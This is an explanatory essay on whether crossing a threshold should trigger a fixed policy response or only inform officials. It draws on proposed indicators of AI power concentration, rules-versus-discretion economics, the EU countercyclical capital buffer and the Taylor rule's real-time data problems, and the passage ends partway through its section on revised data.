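# Automatic triggers versus official judgment when an indicator crosses a threshold, from bank capital to AI power concentration

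## Why governments bind themselves to numbers, and why they hesitate to

Many public policies attach a response to a measured quantity. Bank supervisors consider raising capital requirements when credit grows unusually fast relative to the economy (the credit-to-GDP gap). US competition authorities presume that a merger is illegal when it pushes a concentration score past a set value. An EU member state whose deficit exceeds 3% of GDP risks a procedure that can end in sanctions. In each policy, the measured quantity is an *indicator*, a sign of something important that nobody can observe directly. The *threshold* is the value at which something changes under the policy. Under an *automatic trigger*, crossing the threshold brings a fixed response without a further decision. Under *discretion*, officials choose the response after considering the indicator and everything else they know.

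Researchers have begun to propose indicators for a newer danger, that a small group could use artificial intelligence (AI) to gain power nobody else can check. A government that adopts such indicators must decide whether crossing a threshold should trigger a response fixed in advance or only inform the officials in charge.

The same figure can have different effects under the two approaches. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI publishes this number for information, so a minister who reads it may summon the companies, order a study or do nothing, and none of the five has to change its plans. If a law barred the five from buying more AI chips without a licence once their combined share passed 70%, the same figure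 would halt their purchases, whatever the minister thought of it.

Such a law would have to specify who measures the share, who decides that it has passed 70%, what happens then, and who can stop it. Even the measurement is open to dispute, because Epoch AI's data miss some of the world's chips and the group compares different chips by their peak speed on paper, which does not fully match their usefulness in practice. With a margin of one percentage point, a change of method could decide whether the law applies.

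### What the indicators would measure

AI power concentration occurs when a small group uses its control of AI to gain power over others that existing checks cannot contain. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the extreme form in three parts: AI enables one actor or a few to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes *entrenched*, meaning hard to reverse by ordinary political or legal means. An indicator of the first part gives early warning but little evidence of whether harm will follow, while an indicator of the third may be clear only when a response has become difficult or impossible.

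The most developed indicators measure computing power, which developers need to train and run AI systems, but even these depend on what is counted. Stead and Hobbs give Amazon, Microsoft and Google over two-thirds of global AI computing power between them. By Epoch AI's count, the three own at most about 61%, because five companies own 71% and one of them, Meta, has roughly 10%. Measuring use instead of ownership gives different shares again, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational total at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. Epoch AI also expects the share of the two leading developers to rise. If they hold 20% between them and that share grows by a third each year, it would reach about 40%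 in two and a half years.

The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of what to count. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) analyses a network of commercial relationships among organisations, including 740 in computing and hardware. The top tenth of these account for 85.5% of the group's relationships, which looks extremely concentrated, but the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, is only 0.054, the value that 18 or 19 equal suppliers would produce. Both figures are correct, because the market has many tiny participants and a fair number of large ones. The study counts relationships, not money, and weighting by revenue would probably raise the measured concentration.

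A second group of proposed indicators would measure the share of state functions that AI carries out. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey one leader would remove a check on power, because people can refuse or delay unlawful orders, as some South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which analyzes how people could lose influence step by step, suggests tracking AI's role in legal processes, policy formation and security services, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Measuring any of this would be harder than counting chips, since governments keep much of their military and intelligence work secret.

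Revenue is a third measure. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, observes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP and no country accounts for more than a quarter. An AI developer earning several per cent would therefore be unprecedented, though its revenue alone would not show whether it had any power over governments.

Some researchers would combine such measures. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite measure of an actor's resources, its means of using them, and the reach and strength of its influence. The index is meant to inform policymakers and the public, and the paper lists reducing power to a single number among the common mistakes in measuring power. None of these proposals comes with an established danger level, and *Gradual Disempowerment* lists where the critical thresholds lie as an open research question.

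### Why people may not believe a promise to act

Given so much uncertainty, a government might prefer to watch the indicators and decide when the time comes. The classic economic argument against this is in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). The paper assumes a government that has a fixed objective everyone shares and knows what its actions will do and when. It shows that even this government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a suitable rule. People act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. Once they have acted, a different choice becomes best for the government, and people can foresee this. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, because the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes.

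Kydland and Prescott illustrate the problem with a flood plain. It is best if nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist, the best course is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. A government can announce that it will never build levees, but people who understand its motives know that it will protect any houses that exist, so they build them and the government then builds the levees. A law against building houses there would prevent this because it applies before anyone has a house to lose. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone use it freely, but inventors who expect that will invent less.

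As Kydland and Prescott stress, the officials in these examples take the whole future into account in each decision. But nothing makes later officials weigh how their choices affect the expectations that people formed earlier.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, made the problem precise for inflation. In a simple version of their model, the government's loss in a given year is

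π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they set wages and signed contracts, and b is the gain from each point of surprise inflation. The gain may be lower unemployment, or a fall in the real value of government debt. People form πᵉ first, and the government chooses π afterwards. Since it can no longer affect πᵉ, it minimises its loss by raising inflation until the cost of one more increment, π, equals the gain, b. With b = 2, it chooses inflation of 2.

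| | Government delivers inflation of 0 | Government chooses inflation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0 | loss of 0 | loss of −2 (a gain) |
| People expect 2 | loss of 4 | loss of 2 |

If people expect zero inflation and the government keeps its promise to deliver it, the loss is 0. If the government breaks the promise once, inflation of 2 adds 2²/2 = 2 to the loss but the surprise subtracts 2 × 2 = 4, so the loss is −2. People know the government gains by breaking its word, so they expect inflation of 2. The surprise then disappears, and the country is left with a loss of 2. As the bottom row shows, delivering zero inflation when people expect 2 would be worse, with a loss of 4 through unemployment or a heavier debt. Whatever people expect, the government's loss is 2 lower with inflation of 2 than with inflation of 0, yet everyone would be better off if it could commit itself to zero.

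Concern for its reputation can restrain a government that plays this game every year. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who have seen one broken promise expect high inflation the following year. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 2 now and loses 2 next year. If it cares even slightly less about next year than about this one, it will break that promise, so it can credibly promise only a higher rate. If it gives next year's losses half the weight of this year's, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is two-thirds of a point. If it gives them nine-tenths of the weight, the figure falls to about one-tenth. Reputation can therefore hold inflation between the levels expected under the ideal rule and under full discretion, but it lowers inflation less when the government is impatient.

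The argument also applies to regulating firms, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* includes bank regulation among its main applications. For AI, imagine a regulator announces that it will force any company with more than 30% of the world's AI computing power to sell data centres. If a company stays below the limit, the public suffers no harm. If it grows past the limit, hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on its systems, and a forced sale would disrupt them all. Suppose the sale would then do the public 10 units of harm, while leaving the company alone would do 6. At that point the regulator does best to leave it alone. This is *forbearance*, an authority's choice not to apply a response that its own rules call for. It is reasonable at that moment but bad as a policy, because the company expects it and grows, and the public suffers 6 units of harm that a believable threat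 would have prevented.

Much of a threat's credibility depends on when it applies. A licence requirement that applies before a company buys its next chips is like the law against building on the flood plain. Nobody depends on the new capacity yet, so refusing a licence does little harm and companies can expect it. Reputation will probably help less here than it does with inflation. A central bank shows every year whether it keeps its word, but a regulator might face a dangerous concentration of AI power only once, and if that power became entrenched, the regulator would have no later chance to restore its reputation.

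### Why officials want room to judge

Binding rules have drawbacks, and the policymakers who write them know it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, studied governments that promise to hold their currency at a fixed rate. The stronger the commitment, the more a government loses by abandoning it, and they identify this loss as a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments. The prospect of the loss makes the promise believable, but the government still faces it if circumstances change and the promise becomes harmful.

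Legislators cannot foresee every change in circumstances that would call for an exception. Under the imaginary 70% law, the share of the five largest owners could rise because they bought more chips, but it could also rise because a fire or an export ban removed chips from their smaller rivals. A freeze on purchases by the five would then make a shortage worse. A rise can also be harmless. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the industry's supply chain, draws on a long debate in competition economics to make the point that concentration may increase because efficient firms win customers. The right response depends on why the share rose, and the figure alone does not show whether competition has weakened or worked.

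A threshold that companies know in advance creates a further difficulty, which economists call Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that a pattern observed in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the pattern may be real but depends heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Ownership of chips may be a reasonable sign of control over AI while companies have no reason to disguise it, but a limit on ownership would give them a reason. They could sell data centres to a friendly investor and rent them back, keeping control while their measured share fell.

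*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. This is a problem for automatic triggers, because the responses most likely to restrain a powerful company are also the ones it will try hardest to avoid.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026), an analysis of controls on the military use of AI, argues that when computing power is treated as a single measure of danger, some harmful systems fall below the threshold and some systems above it have nothing to do with weapons. It also warns that if regulators can test compliance only with data and equipment that a few firms control, those firms gain influence over which evidence exists and which risks receive attention. Discretion does not solve this problem, because officials who exercise judgment rely on the same evidence, though they can at least discount a figure they have reason to distrust.

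### Compromises between rules and discretion

Economists who accepted both sets of arguments looked for ways to keep most of the benefit of a commitment while leaving room for the unexpected. One approach is to choose the official carefully. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example above, a banker who gives inflation four times the weight that society does would choose inflation of 0.5 instead of 2. People would expect 0.5, and society's loss would fall from 2 to 0.125.

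In Rogoff's model, the ideal central banker places a large but finite weight on inflation. Judged only by the numbers above, the best banker would care about nothing else. But the model also includes supply shocks, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil, and such a banker would let unemployment swing widely rather than cushion them. The counterpart for AI would be a regulator whose head worries about concentrated power more than the average voter does but would still compromise in a real emergency.

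Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that the government appoint such a conservative banker but keep the power to overrule the appointee, with a penalty for using it. Suppose the penalty, in embarrassment and lost trust, is 3. In ordinary times a surprise is worth 2 to the government, as in the table, so it leaves the banker alone. In a crisis that doubles b to 4, a surprise is worth 8, and overruling becomes worthwhile. The banker can foresee this and gives way, so the government may never have to use its power. For this to work, the penalty must be high enough to protect the banker from pressure every year, but low enough that the government would still correct the banker in a disaster.

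British law has a power of this kind, which lets the Treasury give the Bank of England instructions on monetary policy for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances. Nobody can define those circumstances exactly, so a government that merely finds the Bank inconvenient could try to use the power too. An *escape clause* is a provision in a rule that suspends the rule under stated conditions. An *override* is broader and covers any political act that sets a rule aside, whether or not the rule provides for it.

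A third approach limits what officials may do but leaves them free within the limit. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) considered a central bank that knows something about the economy that the public does not. Discretion lets the bank use this knowledge, but also lets it claim every year that conditions justify more inflation. For a broad class of economies, the best arrangement is a simple legal cap on inflation that does not depend on the bank's record, below which the bank may do as it likes. The stronger the bank's temptation to inflate relative to the importance of its private knowledge, the lower the cap should be. If the temptation is severe and the knowledge unimportant, the cap should be low enough that it always binds, which leaves the bank no discretion.

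In an example from Athey and colleagues, the ideal inflation rate depends on a quantity θ that only the central bank can see and that averages zero. A central bank with complete freedom responds to θ exactly as it should, but it also adds U points of inflation, where U is the natural rate of unemployment, because it is tempted to push unemployment down. A rule that fixes inflation at zero removes both the excess inflation and the response to θ. Complete freedom produces smaller average losses than the fixed rule only if the variance of θ is more than 2U². The case for discretion therefore depends on how much officials know that a rule could not take into account, and on how far that outweighs their temptation.

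For power concentration, the equivalent of an inflation cap would be a minimum response that officials must make when an indicator crosses its threshold, though they could go further. It would be a minimum because regulators of powerful companies are tempted to do too little, whereas central banks are tempted to inflate too much. The model also assumes that the authority wants what society wants. That is doubtful where the government itself gains from the concentration, for example by replacing soldiers who might refuse an order, and the argument for a binding minimum is then stronger than the model implies.

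### How sure officials should be before acting

An indicator can give a false alarm, or it can miss a real danger. The cost of each error determines how much certainty a response requires. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given that the indicator has crossed its threshold. Acting is a mistake if the danger is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Waiting is a mistake if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper course when

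p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

where C_miss stands for the part of the harm that the response would have prevented.

Suppose that an unnecessary licence requirement does 10 units of harm and a missed danger does 90. The government should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. Suppose also that 5 out of every 100 situations are dangerous, and that the indicator crosses its threshold in 4 of those 5 and in 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Of the 23 alarms, 4 are real, or about 17%. Most alarms are false, but 17% is above 10%, so the government should still require licences after every alarm. If the response is instead a forced sale of data centres, and an unnecessary sale does 40 units of harm, the required probability rises to 40 / (40 + 90), or about 31%, and a 17% chance of danger does not justify the sale. This is the reasoning behind a *response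 ladder*, a series of thresholds each tied to a stronger response than the last. Drastic measures should wait for an indicator that gives fewer false alarms than a mild measure requires.

The formula is only as reliable as the loss estimates that go into it. Entrenchment would make a miss extremely damaging, and if C_miss in the example were 990 instead of 90, a 1% chance would be enough to require licences. Almost any alarm would then justify action, based on an estimate that nobody can check.

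Officials may also weigh false alarms and misses by how each would affect them. A regulator who would be blamed for a false alarm this year, but whose successors would be blamed for a miss, might privately give both a weight of 40 and wait until the danger was more likely than not. An automatic trigger avoids that bias by treating every crossing as a 17% chance of danger, but it also leaves out what officials know about the particular case, such as the fire at a rival's data centre.

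### From information to automatic response

Legislators can combine automatic triggers with official judgment. The table shows how five designs, ordered by how much they leave to officials, would apply to the imaginary 70% limit.

| Design | What follows when the share passes 70% | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | An office publishes the figure | Nobody needs to, since no response is due |
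| Comply-or-explain | The regulator requires licences or gives public reasons for not doing so | The regulator, by giving its reasons |
| Rebuttable presumption | Licensing applies unless the companies prove that their share poses no danger | The companies, if their evidence convinces the regulator or a court |
| Mandatory response with an escape clause | The regulator must require licences unless conditions stated in the law hold | Whoever has the authority to declare that the conditions hold |
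| Fully automatic | Licensing begins at once | Only the legislature by changing the law, or a court by striking it down |

*Guided discretion* lies between the first two designs, in that a published formula gives a reference answer and officials may depart from it. If they must explain each departure, the design becomes comply-or-explain.

Each step down the table makes it harder for officials to openly decline to act after a threshold is crossed, but they may still be able to avoid acting by choosing what to measure. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. If the five largest owners had a higher proportion of uninstalled chips than their rivals, a regulator that counted only working chips would report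 a lower share for them than one that counted every chip sold. If the reported share were below 70%, even a fully automatic law would not be triggered.

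## The countercyclical capital buffer: a published formula that authorities may depart from

Banks fund themselves partly with capital, the money that shareholders have put in or left in the business, and losses use up this capital before they reach depositors. The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra layer of capital that authorities can require when credit grows dangerously fast and release when losses arrive. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, designed the buffer in 2010 after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and European countries have been able to use it since 2014. The buffer is an example of guided discretion, because the Committee published a formula for its size but left the decision to national authorities.

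The buffer is meant to protect lending as well as banks. A bank that has lost capital can meet its requirements by lending less, and when many banks do this in a recession, the recession gets worse. If the authority lowers the buffer requirement then, banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The requirement is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. At a rate of 1.25%, a bank with €100 billion of such assets in the country must hold another €1.25 billion of capital.

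Officials choose the buffer rate, but the law sets much of what happens to a bank that does not meet the requirement. Austria's Financial Market Authority (FMA) explains in *Details about the Countercyclical Capital Buffer (CCyB)* that a bank without enough capital to cover all its buffers faces limits on payouts such as dividends and must draw up a plan to conserve capital.

### How the formula turns credit into a buffer rate

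The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, sets out the calculation in its *Summary Compliance Report* (2024). The calculation starts with the credit-to-GDP ratio, which is the debt of households and non-financial companies divided by GDP over the past four quarters. Countries differ widely in how much they borrow, so the formula compares each country's ratio with its own long-run trend. The difference, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap.

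A statistical tool called the Hodrick–Prescott filter produces the trend. If yₜ is the ratio in quarter t and gₜ is the trend, the filter picks the trend that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first part grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. λ sets the weight of the second part relative to the first. If λ were zero, the trend would match the data exactly and the gap would always be zero, while a very large λ would make the trend almost a straight line. The Basel formula uses 400,000, which makes the trend bend so slowly that a credit boom lasting several years shows up as a gap. The filter is also one-sided. The trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter because officials cannot wait for later data, though statisticians may later revise the data that officials used.

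A simple schedule then converts the gap into a reference rate.

| Credit-to-GDP gap (x, in percentage points) | Reference buffer rate |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0% |
| Between 2 and 10 | −0.625 + 0.3125x |
| Above 10 | 2.5% |

A gap of 6 points gives a rate of −0.625 + 0.3125 × 6 = 1.25%. Authorities set the actual rate in quarter-point steps. The ESRB describes the schedule as ad hoc, so 2 and 10 may not be the exact points at which credit becomes dangerous.

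In September 2025, Austria's credit-to-GDP ratio was 139.1%, 16.6 points below its trend. The formula gives a buffer rate of zero for any gap below 2 points, and the FMA also lists the actual rate as 0%. If the trend had not moved, the ratio would have had to rise by more than 18 points before the formula gave a rate above zero.

### What authorities must publish and explain

Under the Basel guidance of 2010, the gap is a useful starting point but sometimes gives misleading signals, so authorities should also use other information and their own judgment. EU law adopted the same principle. Each member state names a single authority that calculates the gap, decides whether credit has become excessive, sets the rate and can later change it or cut it to zero. The only outside check on the rate is that the European Central Bank (ECB) may raise it, but not lower it, in countries that belong to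 the common system of bank supervision.

The ESRB's Recommendation ESRB/2014/1 relies on disclosure instead of a binding rule. Every quarter, authorities should publish the gap, the ratio behind it, the rate the formula gives and the data sources. Those that think another version of the gap suits their economy better may calculate one, but they should publish it next to the standard version and justify the difference. Where data exist, they should also publish at least one measure from each of six other groups, including property prices, the strength of banks' balance sheets and the burden of private debt. They should also tell the public what information they used and how they used it. An authority that does not follow some part of the recommendation has to justify this to the ESRB, a procedure the ESRB calls "act or explain".

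These duties apply even when an authority leaves its rate unchanged. In September 2025 the Czech National Bank kept its rate and published a justification for doing so (CNB 2025). Slovakia's central bank, NBS, reported a gap of −12.27% and a reference rate of zero for 31 March 2026, but noted that neither figure is currently meaningful for setting the buffer because the time series is too short. Publishing the figures meets the duty, even though they may matter little to the decision.

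Comply-or-explain began with the Cadbury Committee's 1992 code on British corporate governance. Companies listed in London had to follow the code or tell their shareholders why they had not. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance rose over time, but that companies departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative reasons. Shareholders can respond to a poor explanation by selling their shares or voting against the directors. A bank authority that gives a poor explanation probably faces less pressure, since banks have little reason to complain about a buffer that is too low and the ESRB can criticise a rate but cannot change it.

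In its own assessment, the ESRB graded 31 authorities (those of 30 countries and the ECB) on their conduct between 2017 and 2022. It found 28 fully compliant overall and the other three, in Liechtenstein, Slovenia and Sweden, largely compliant. All 31 received the top grade for following the recommendation's general principles, one of which makes the gap the common starting point for decisions. Seven central bank officials from different countries did the grading, and none graded their own institution.

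Nearly every authority scored so well because the grading standards test whether it calculates the gap, considers other indicators, publishes the figures and gives reasons. The grades don't depend on how close the actual rate is to the formula's rate. Sweden lost marks mainly for failing to publish indicators, although its banks face high capital buffers by European standards. A law that copied these duties for AI indicators would get the figures published but wouldn't ensure that anybody acted on them.

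### Whether the formula influences decisions

Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, tested whether European authorities follow the formula. Using quarterly data on the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland from the end of 2014 to the end of 2023, they compared each announced rate with the rate the formula had given two quarters earlier, since credit and GDP figures arrive late. If authorities followed the formula, the announced rate should be about one point higher when the formula's rate is one point higher. The estimated effect was −0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A delay of four quarters made no difference. When they replaced the formula's rate with the gap and the ratio themselves, these explained only about 5% of the variation in announced rates.

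This result needs careful interpretation because the formula gave a rate of zero in at least three-quarters of all cases in those years. Half of the gaps in the data were below −16.75, so Austria's recent reading is fairly typical. Most of the rates that authorities set were also zero. Many authorities therefore matched the formula quarter after quarter, but a statistical test that looks for rates moving together does not count this agreement. The test does show that when rates changed, the formula was not the reason.

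Döme and Sigmund also tested the other variables that the ESRB recommends, such as house prices, loan growth and the current account, which authorities might have used instead of the gap. They concluded that these do not drive decisions either, though household lending may be an exception in their own estimates. In three of the six versions of this test, household lending that had grown 10 points faster over two years went with a buffer 0.25 to 0.4 points higher, a statistically significant link. These three versions do not fully separate differences between countries from changes within them, so the link may only mean that countries with fast-growing household debt also tend to have cautious authorities.

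Two other features of a country explained more. Some authorities have a policy of requiring a buffer even in normal times, and their rates were about one percentage point higher than elsewhere. Adding this policy to the formula raised the share of variation explained to 44%. That is partly true by definition, since an authority whose policy is to keep a 1% buffer will usually have a rate about one percentage point higher than an authority without such a policy.

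Buffer rates also seemed to depend on who pays for bank supervision. In most versions of the test, they were about half a percentage point higher in countries where banks contribute nothing. Döme and Sigmund suggest that banks may gain influence over supervisors they pay for, or that supervisors who depend on such payments may lack resources. The evidence is thin because banks contribute nothing in only seven countries, and two of these, Sweden and the Czech Republic, kept a buffer for normal times throughout the period.

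Earlier studies that Döme and Sigmund review reached similar conclusions about the credit-to-GDP gap. Edge and Liang (2022) examined how countries organise responsibility for financial stability and found that stronger governance arrangements and faster credit growth made a country more likely to raise its buffer, but the gap did not. Herz and Keller (2023) looked only at countries that had already used the buffer. They found that house price growth over five years and the share of bad loans had an effect, but the gap did not. The studies disagree about which economic variables matter, but in all three, institutions or other indicators predict decisions better than the gap, which is the official starting point.

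### What the formula would have done before 2008

The formula does well when tested on the crisis that inspired it, which makes it harder to excuse authorities for ignoring it. Döme and Sigmund calculate the rates it would have given in 2005 and 2006, and list 20 countries with a positive rate, including Ireland, Spain, Greece, the United Kingdom and the United States. At least one database of financial crises records a crisis in each of them between 2007 and 2009.

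They then calculated how much extra capital EU banks would have needed if those rates had been binding. The total rises from about €166 billion in early 2004 to €287 billion at the end of 2006 (the paper's summary gives €289 billion). Eurostat estimates that supporting financial institutions cost EU governments about €240 billion between 2007 and 2017. Döme and Sigmund conclude that the buffer could have saved taxpayers much of that money, and they dispute, at least for this crisis, the common view that the gap reacts too slowly to be useful.

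The comparison favours the formula in several ways. Döme and Sigmund describe their figure as an upper bound, because it assumes that banks would have added the whole requirement to the capital they already had. If banks had met only a fifth of it from spare capital, the increase would have been about €230 billion, less than governments spent. A total for the whole EU also does not show where the capital would have been, and extra capital in a sound French bank does not help a failing bank elsewhere. Germany, whose government rescued several banks, is not among the 20 countries. The Basel Committee also designed the formula after the crisis, when it already knew which countries had suffered, so success on this test is weak evidence of how the formula would handle the next crisis.

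### A buffer for normal times

The COVID-19 pandemic changed policy. In the years before it, many countries had negative gaps, other indicators also showed no sign of excessive credit, and most authorities kept their buffers at or near zero. The pandemic then threatened banks with losses unrelated to a credit boom. Authorities that had built up buffers released them in March 2020, but the others had nothing to release. Germany had decided in 2019 to introduce a rate of 0.25%, but banks get up to 12 months to prepare for an increase, and the German authority cancelled the buffer before it took effect.

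A growing number of authorities set a positive neutral rate, a buffer that banks must hold even when risks are neither high nor low. The ESRB counted seven that had adopted such a rate by 2022, at between 1% and 2%. Supporters argue that this makes capital available for a sudden shock of any kind. They also point out that banks hesitate to run down capital on their own, because investors may take it as a sign of weakness and supervisors may object, whereas an official release applies to all banks at once.

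Dissatisfaction with the gap itself added to the appeal. One problem is that the trend moves slowly. The boom before 2008 pulled it upwards, and it stayed high after borrowing fell, leaving a large negative gap for years. Hamilton (2018) criticised the filter more generally for creating patterns that are not in the underlying data, although Drehmann and Yetman (2018) found that his proposed alternative did no better.

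Dividing credit by GDP creates another problem. Repullo and Saurina (2011) pointed out that the gap tends to move in the opposite direction to output, so a buffer based on it could make recessions worse. Suppose that credit and annual GDP are both 100 and the trend ratio is 100%, so the gap is zero. If GDP falls by 4% in a recession while credit stays the same, the ratio rises to about 104%. With the trend unchanged, the gap is now more than 4 points and the formula gives a buffer rate of about 0.7%, although borrowing has not increased. Banks would have to find extra capital just when they should be drawing down their buffers. An automatic trigger would raise the requirement every time this happened, while officials with discretion could see that GDP had fallen and ignore the reading.

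In 2014 the ESRB still considered the gap the best single indicator for the EU as a whole. Ten years later, it noted the "diminishing prominence" of the gap in authorities' decisions and a growing awareness of its weaknesses. In 2025 the ECB and the ESRB jointly argued for giving it less prominence. Austria changed its method in October 2025 and now considers 16 indicators, covering banks, the private sector, the economy, financial markets and the gap. In the latest assessment, only two of the 16 had reached a critical value, which the FMA judged too few to justify a buffer. Hungary's central bank keeps a neutral rate of 1% and decided in March 2026 that nothing higher was warranted, although risks in the property market were increasing (MNB, 2026).

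The Czech Republic has moved furthest from the formula. According to the CNB's *Provision of a general nature I/2026* (2026), the standard gap was −4.8 points at the end of 2025, which gives a rate of zero. The CNB's own version of the gap, which it considers better suited to the Czech economy, was 2.1 points and implied a rate of 0.25%. On 4 June 2026 all six board members present voted to raise the actual rate from 1.25% to 1.5%. According to the minutes (CNB, 2026), they did so because lending to households and companies was growing strongly, house prices were still rising, and banks were setting aside less money against bad loans. The minutes do not mention the credit-to-GDP gap in their discussion of the buffer.

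Board members acknowledged that geopolitical risks made the increase hard to time, but most thought the bank could release the buffer quickly if conditions worsened. The new rate applies from July 2027. In September the board left the rate unchanged but warned that a further increase had become more likely (*The Czech National Bank leaves the countercyclical capital buffer rate at 1.5%*).

### Sound learning or an empty guide

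Much of this looks like sensible learning. Between 2015 and 2023, European authorities set an average rate of 0.30%, while the formula gave an average of 0.16%. By that measure, they departed from the formula mostly by asking banks for more, although regulators with discretion might be expected to use it to do too little. If they had followed the formula strictly, banks in many countries would have had no buffer to release in the pandemic.

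A positive neutral rate also makes the authority's task easier. An authority that waits for a warning must demand more capital during a boom, when banks are profitable and few people see any danger. With a positive neutral rate, banks already hold some of that capital before the authority has to argue for more, so the rule takes effect early, like Kydland and Prescott's ban on building in the flood plain. In effect, these authorities used their discretion to adopt a simpler rule than the one they were given.

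Other parts of the record are harder to defend. The higher average comes largely from the minority of countries with a neutral rate, while most authorities set the buffer at zero most of the time. If authorities had replaced a poor indicator with better ones, their decisions should follow the better ones, but Döme and Sigmund found little sign of this apart from household lending. Decisions may also depend on how the supervisor is funded, which should not matter. No one has shown that the published explanations are good, and Döme and Sigmund propose a systematic study of them for future research.

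A strong credit boom would be a better test, but few European countries have had one since the buffer became available. The Czech increases suggest that at least one authority will act on broad evidence while the formula still gives zero. But an authority that wanted to avoid a quarrel with its banks could use the same freedom to do nothing when the gap was above 10, by stressing whichever indicators showed little risk. Anyone could still calculate the formula's rate and ask why the actual rate was lower. That question will embarrass an authority less if it has spent years publishing the gap with a note that the figure is not meaningful.

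## Triggers that run on data later revised: the Taylor rule, the credit gap and the Sahm rule

Officials have to act on *real-time data*, the figures as they stand on the day of the decision. Statistical offices often revise those figures months or years later, so an indicator that appeared to be above its threshold may turn out to have been below it. Economists have studied the problem most closely in monetary policy, where they can compare the data central bankers had with the later revisions.

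### The Taylor rule in the 1970s

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, uses to steer the economy:

R = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

R is the interest rate and π is inflation over the past year. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its potential, roughly the most it can produce without pushing up inflation. The gap is negative in a slump. The constants reflect an inflation target of 2% and a neutral interest rate of 2% after inflation. If inflation is 2% and the output gap is zero, the formula gives a rate of 4%.

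Nobody can observe potential output, so economists estimate it from past growth. When Taylor applied the rule to the 1970s, he found that the Federal Reserve had kept interest rates well below the formula's rate, and concluded that it would have avoided that decade's high inflation by following the rule. But he used figures that nobody had in the 1970s. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, repeated the exercise with the official figures available in each quarter from late 1968 to 1979. On those figures, the formula's rate was close to the rate the Federal Reserve set.

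Most of the difference came from the output gap. In 1969 the official estimate showed about two points more slack in the economy than later data do, and by 1975 the error exceeded ten points. Since the rule gives the output gap a weight of one half, these errors lowered the formula's rate by about one point in 1969 and more than five by 1975. Inflation figures were also more than a point too low for two years before inflation surged in 1974, which lowered the rate by another 1.5 points.

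Officials assumed that the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s would continue. In 1970 they estimated that potential output was growing 4.3% a year, but actual growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged 2.8%. They lowered the estimate in steps and did not reach 3% until 1979. They also believed that unemployment could fall to 4% without raising inflation, while later estimates of that level were about 6%. By a rule of thumb of the time, each point of unemployment corresponded to three points of output, so this mistake alone could make the output gap look six points worse than it was.

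Orphanides calculates that inflation could stay at 8% if officials kept believing the output gap was −6% when it was really zero.

| | Output gap that officials believe (−6) | True output gap (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate from the formula | 1 + 12 − 3 = 10% | 1 + 12 + 0 = 13% |
| Rate after 8% inflation | 2% | 5% |

With the mistaken gap, the interest rate after inflation is 2%, which is neutral and so doesn't push inflation down. Inflation would stay six points above the rule's target even though officials were following the rule exactly.

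The minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy committee show that such estimates influenced decisions. In August 1970 its members split six to six over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued that without further easing, output would still be 5.5% to 6% below potential by mid-1971, and the committee eased.

Discretion therefore failed in the same way as the rule would have, because both relied on the same estimates. But in 1976 the Federal Reserve kept its rate about two points above the formula's. The formula would have given that higher rate if the output gap had been four points smaller than the official one, and in January 1977 the government cut its estimate of potential output for 1976 by four points. Orphanides suggests that policymakers may have anticipated some of the revision, whereas an automatic rule would have used the old estimate until the government changed it.

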